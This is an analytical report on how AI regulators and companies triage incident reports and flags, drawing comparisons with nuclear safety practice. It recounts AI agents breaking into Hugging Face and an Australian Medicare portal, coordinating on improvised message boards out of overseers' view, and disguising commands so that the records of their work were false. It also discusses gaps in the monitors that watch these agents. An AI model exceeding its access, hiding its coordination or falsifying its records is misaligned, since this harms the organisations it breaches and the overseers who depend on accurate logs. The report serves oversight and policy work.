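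The laws say much more about what companies must send than about what the recipient must do with it.

Article 73 gives a national authority seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. It doesn't set out how to rank reports, and it doesn't require the authority to publish its reasons for taking no action or the share of reports it studies. As a useful safeguard, the authority must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If a national official underestimates a report, someone at the Commission might still notice its importance or connect it with a similar case in another country. This works only if the Commission assigns someone to look for those connections, which the NRC had not done before the damage at Davis-Besse.

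Under the code of practice, companies should update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office can therefore reassess an incident when it learns more, as the NRC's clearinghouse does with items marked "continue to follow". Companies should also look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and incident databases. The code does not specify how the AI Office should choose which reports to investigate.

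SB 53 comes closest to a rule about review. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send, but it only "may" review reports from members of the public, so it could legally leave all of those unread if it became busy. The law doesn't define "review", so a quick reading might be enough to meet the requirement.

A backlog seems most likely among reports from the public. A few large developers will probably send few reports, because the threshold is high. Members of the public have no such limit, and many will describe events that do not meet the legal definition. The office could still learn from those reports, as the Wisconsin trooper did from drivers' complaints about the Cobalt.

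From 2027, the office must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, but only about those it has reviewed. Unless it also publishes the number of reports it received, nobody will be able to calculate a review rate, and unread reports will not appear at all. The office could solve this by publishing how many reports it received, how many its staff read, and how many they reviewed in depth.

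New York's office is also to publish annual reports, but companies have not started reporting to it. It is not yet known how the office will sort the companies' reports.

There are no official figures yet from which to calculate a review rate for any of these authorities, so it is too early to claim that they are setting aside important reports. Under the laws as written, an authority could do so without having to explain its choice.

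### What recipients do in other industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared reporting systems by purpose, who sends and receives reports, type of incident, how close the event came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, the reporter's anonymity, and what happens after a report. The responses they distinguished were sharing information with other organisations, disclosing it, auditing a company and taking regulatory action.

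Some organisations that receive reports mainly pass them on to others. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports about many kinds of emergency, then sends those about pollution to the environmental regulator and those about trains to the rail regulator. People can report an emergency without knowing which agency is responsible, and the centre can sort reports by subject without having to judge which are important. An AI reporting centre could do something similar, since a single chatbot might cause problems that fall to different agencies, such as giving dangerous medical advice, leaking private data and helping a criminal.

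In other fields, each level filters reports for the level above. Reports about pesticides can move through five levels, including local, state and national systems. The IAEA generally requires a country to have its own national system before it joins the international one for nuclear incidents. The international staff then mainly receive reports of events that other countries could learn from. This filtering has the same drawback as the OECD's two models. If a local official sees nothing unusual in a report, the national office may never receive it. National staff could sample the reports that were not forwarded, or at least count them by type.

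In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. AI reporting could develop in the same way. Without coordination, authorities in California, New York and Brussels could each receive a report about the same model without anyone comparing the three.

Wei and Heim also found that a single system rarely works well for both learning and punishment. A company will tell a regulator less if the regulator can fine it for what it reveals. NASA's aviation system avoids this problem, but copying it is difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, so a voluntary system might also attract few of them.

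Their framework is useful for designing a reporting system, but it covers little about triage. A recipient could answer all seven questions and still have no rule for choosing which ten of 1,000 reports to investigate. The earlier simulation tested four ways to choose AI reports, but it assumed that the authority already knew how much damage each report described.

### Reports that nobody files

For now, AI authorities probably miss more incidents because they go unreported than because of poor screening. Legal thresholds exclude most events from mandatory reporting, and companies have reasons not to report them voluntarily. McGregor thinks the main reason is liability. If a product harms someone, that person's lawyer would want the company's frank internal account of what happened. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000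 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor argues that such cases make the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to write them down.

He suggests that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because companies and agencies already have experience sharing that kind of information. This may well be the easiest way to begin, but a security database would miss many of the harms in the AI Incident Database, including invented legal citations and conversations that may have encouraged someone's delusions.

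Researchers can estimate how many events go unreported if they have independent evidence of those events. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. No comparable figure exists for AI incidents. A harmful conversation with a chatbot may leave no trace outside the company's records, so an authority would need access to a sample of those records to make such an estimate.

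Users are also more likely to complain to a company than to an authority. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. The company that makes a chatbot often also provides the service, so most of the early warnings are probably in its own complaint queue.

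## How AI companies handle flags and reports about their own systems

AI companies receive three kinds of warnings. Software flags conversations in which a user may be planning harm. Software also flags actions by the company's own AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, opening files and using websites. Staff, users and outside researchers also report problems. In several cases in 2025 and 2026, a company had a warning, or records in which it could have found one, weeks or months before it told anyone outside the company.

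### Flags on users' conversations

*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company handles ChatGPT conversations in which a user may be planning to hurt someone else. Software detects these conversations and sends them to a small team that is trained in the company's rules and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

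OpenAI gave no figures in that description for the number of flagged conversations, the share that a person reads or the time this takes, so readers cannot tell whether the team is keeping up with the flags.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes counts of banned accounts and successful appeals. Appeals help reveal false alarms, because people who lose their accounts unfairly have a reason to complain. But nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a dangerous conversation, so these counts don't measure how many the company misses.

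Companies have less discretion over child sexual abuse material. When they become aware of an apparent case, US law requires them to report it to an outside national clearinghouse, even if they think the case is not serious.

### Flags on the company's own agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some company systems and might try to change the safeguards on them. According to IT Brief Australia, a monitor built with the GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each agent's actions and written reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people then investigate them.

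In about five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that about 1,000 of them reached human reviewers with a moderate severity rating, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No session got the highest rating, which OpenAI reserves for rare and very serious cases, such as an agent consistently scheming against the company.

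If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people reviewed no more than one session in 20,000 because of these alerts. That is reasonable if the monitor rarely misses anything important. The evidence is that it flagged every case staff had separately reported, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases staff reported. If they reported ten, the monitor could still be missing about a quarter of such cases. Staff also tend to notice obvious cases, which are probably the easiest for software to catch.

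A bigger problem was that the monitoring did not cover everything. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it had concentrated this kind of monitoring on internal coding rather than on research work, such as training and testing new models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and opened files on an Australian government website were doing research work. The NRC's precursor programme had a similar gap when diesel generators failed without a licensee event report (LER).

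### Reports from staff, users and researchers

Staff may notice odd behaviour that the software was not designed to find, but someone with the authority to act has to hear about it. Users can report a bad answer from within a chatbot, but they usually explain little, so a screener may not know whether the user was harmed or just annoyed.

Outside researchers usually provide better evidence. In 2023, a group led by Milad Nasr found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings about 90 days later. Such deadlines are common in computer security. They give a company time to fix the problem but prevent it from keeping the report secret indefinitely by setting it aside.

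AI companies' channels for reporting ordinary security faults have not always accepted reports about a model's behaviour. When OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of security faults in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that would pass reports on to every company affected. The centre would be particularly useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's.

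A response time for such reports would mean little unless the company said what it was timing, since an automatic reply within a minute doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Companies could publish the time until a qualified person reads a report, the time until they decide what to do, and the share of reports they set aside.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not intended the break-in. On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

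The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not identify its agents' likely role until 20 July, the day after an internal alert, and then told Hugging Face.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
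| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed, leading to evidence that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and made repairs; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

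The responders read the warning of 27 June but did not treat it as a reason to stop the test, although they understood that the agents were using a message board to communicate. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or its significance. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, the people who had to make the decision lacked information that other employees had.

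OpenAI's report gives no reason for letting the test continue in June. One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so suspicious activity is easy to explain away. The operators who blamed a faulty sensor for their loose-parts alarm made a similar mistake. The on-call staff would be easier to judge if OpenAI published how many similar alerts the staff handled that month and how many were false alarms.

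Most of the agents' activity between 8 and 13 July seems to have gone unread. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a second message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had records of this activity, but its account mentions no alert between the restart of the tests and 19 July.

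The failure to act in May and June may also have made the later problem worse. OpenAI had trained some of the agents involved while the first message board was in use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in some cases the training rewarded agents for using unintended methods. Unlike a stuck valve, an AI model in training can learn to repeat a fault that nobody corrects. This is a good reason to review warnings from training quickly, even if the behavior has done no harm yet.

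OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since extended its monitoring to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it knowing what the monitor had to find. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so another alert might not have been enough. The new rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because the activity on 27 June was real and staff could not have dismissed it as a false alarm. The rule would have helped only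 if somebody had rated the alert serious enough for it to apply.

No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of these decisions. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 records of agents' work. They took no payment, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They could therefore say a great deal about what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the agents in June.

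### Eighty-three days to notify Australia

In June, OpenAI gave an agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

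Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament. The dates are in Australian time, so the 19 June breach happened on 18 June in the United States.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
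| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials had been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

For the first 54 days, evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records, but apparently nobody had recognised it. OpenAI found the breach only because it began searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Australia's systems had not detected it either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

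The next 29 days were a different kind of failure because OpenAI's security team knew about the breach. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but addressing the second required a rule about who must notify the victim and how soon.

OpenAI then sent its notice to an address for public reports of security problems. Staff checked this inbox once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours. They first treated it as a report of a possible weakness to verify. This is a sensible way to handle a tip from a stranger, but it was too slow for a company's report that its own agent had already got in. OpenAI could also have telephoned the agency or contacted the national cybersecurity authorities.

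The email also seems to have understated the problem. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In a later statement reported by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but anyone who ranked the report by its first description could have ranked it too low.

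OpenAI's search had also found activity at three other Australian public bodies. In one case the agents seem only to have obtained public information, and their attempts to get around access controls failed. A plant's corrective action programme would still record those attempts, because they show what the agents would try.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer then told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

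### Anthropic's disclosure in July

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one at least 91 days after it happened.

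What went wrong with triage is harder to identify in this case because the dates don't show when Anthropic's staff first noticed the breaches. They might have missed them at the time, or noticed something odd and dismissed it as part of the test. Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the admission may have prompted Anthropic, too, to go back through old records. If so, the evidence had probably been recorded but not read.

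Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems. A cluster of disclosures after one famous attack might mean that agents had suddenly become more dangerous, or that companies had started looking for such cases. Companies could help readers judge which explanation is right by publishing the date of each event, the date they discovered it and the date they told the victim.

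### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people. It banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

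OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the account and considered a referral. People read the conversations and took them seriously, but the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. Faster reading or a more sensitive monitor would not have changed the result.

A requirement for an imminent plan is hard to meet in a chatbot conversation, because somebody may describe violent fantasies for weeks without mentioning a place or a date. Police may also know things that the company does not. In this case, officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. The conversations might have looked more urgent to someone who knew this.

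OpenAI changed its rules after the attack. It told the Canadian government that it no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence before it made a referral, and that it would refer the banned account under the new criteria. It also said the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Banning an account can block a login, but it does not alert anyone who could check whether the user is dangerous.

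The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since OpenAI's reviewers may have seen many accounts with similar conversations whose owners never hurt anyone. The police also might not have prevented the attack even if OpenAI had told them. But when a company lowers its threshold, it should apply the new one to cases it recently set aside, since some of the people involved may still be dangerous.

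### How this differs from nuclear practice

The NRC publishes the five criteria that INL uses to screen event reports, so outsiders can disagree with them and check whether a particular report meets one. OpenAI also has a clear rule that staff must pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. But the rule depends on a list of the behaviours that would trigger each level of response, and OpenAI was still developing that list in August.

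OpenAI's rule is stricter in one respect than the practice of the NRC's clearinghouse, which gives an uncertain report the lower level and keeps following it. The difference makes sense because most nuclear event reports describe something already over, while an agent may still be attacking someone as staff decide what to do.

Another difference is that the NRC uses second readers even for its analysts' quick decisions, while OpenAI's account of 27 June mentions only the advice of on-call staff. A second reader from outside the testing team might have asked why the agents were communicating at all. However, about a dozen people discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, so more readers are not much help if they all have to apply the same threshold.

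Companies could also audit sessions that their software does not flag, but random sampling is difficult with so many sessions. If reviewers studied 3,000 of 20 million unflagged sessions and found nothing important, the upper limit on important sessions among the 20 million would still be about 20,000. Following the NRC's old practice of rechecking at least 10% of reports would mean reading two million sessions.

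A better method is to plant test cases. Staff can write sessions in which an agent breaks a rule, mix them with real ones and count how many of the planted ones the monitor catches. OpenAI already runs tests like this, so it could publish the share caught. Planted cases include only problems somebody has imagined, so reviewers should still study some real sessions, especially those the monitor scored just below the alert threshold.

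OpenAI's search through old training and test runs was also valuable, since it found the Medicare breach. But OpenAI was looking for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack, so the results can't be used to estimate how many problems of other kinds remain.

Agents can also falsify the records of their own work, a problem that plants rarely face. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained some false output because agents had disguised one command as another. These were small tests, and the disguises were mainly aimed at the software that scored the agents. An auditor still needs some independent records, such as network logs, to check what an agent did.

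The NRC's clearinghouse receives every LER, but AI companies mostly choose which of their flags outsiders see, because the new legal reporting duties cover few events that cause no serious harm. OpenAI also chose the period that Wijk and colleagues would investigate. An outside recipient with access to every serious alert could have asked about the 27 June decision before the attack on Hugging Face.

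### Privacy and false alarms

AI companies have good reasons not to send every flagged conversation to an outside body. People tell chatbots about illness, crimes they have suffered and thoughts they would never act on. If they expected the police to read these conversations, some would stop asking for help. A mistaken visit by armed officers can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

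False alarms are a serious problem when real threats are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 20 of them are planning an attack. The company's software flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users:

- Real threats flagged: 18
- False alarms: about 10,000
- Share of flagged users who are a real threat: 18 out of 10,018, or about one in 557

The police could not properly investigate all of these people, and nearly all of them would be harmless. If the company's reviewers referred 200 cases that included 12 of the real threats, the police would have a much more manageable list, but the company would have set aside six people who were planning attacks. An independent reviewer could test the threshold by studying a sample of the conversations that were set aside, with names removed, without exposing thousands of users to the police.

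These reasons are much weaker for a company's own agents. A training run on public statistics usually contains no private customer conversations, and the main harm from a false alarm is a paused experiment. Companies may still want to protect details of unreleased models, and publishing a security weakness before it is fixed could help criminals. But companies could report such details confidentially, as pilots do to NASA.

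The volume also looks manageable. OpenAI's monitor sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to people in five months, roughly nine per working day. The number has probably risen since OpenAI extended monitoring to training and testing, but a small outside team could still read at least the most serious alerts and find out what the company did about each.
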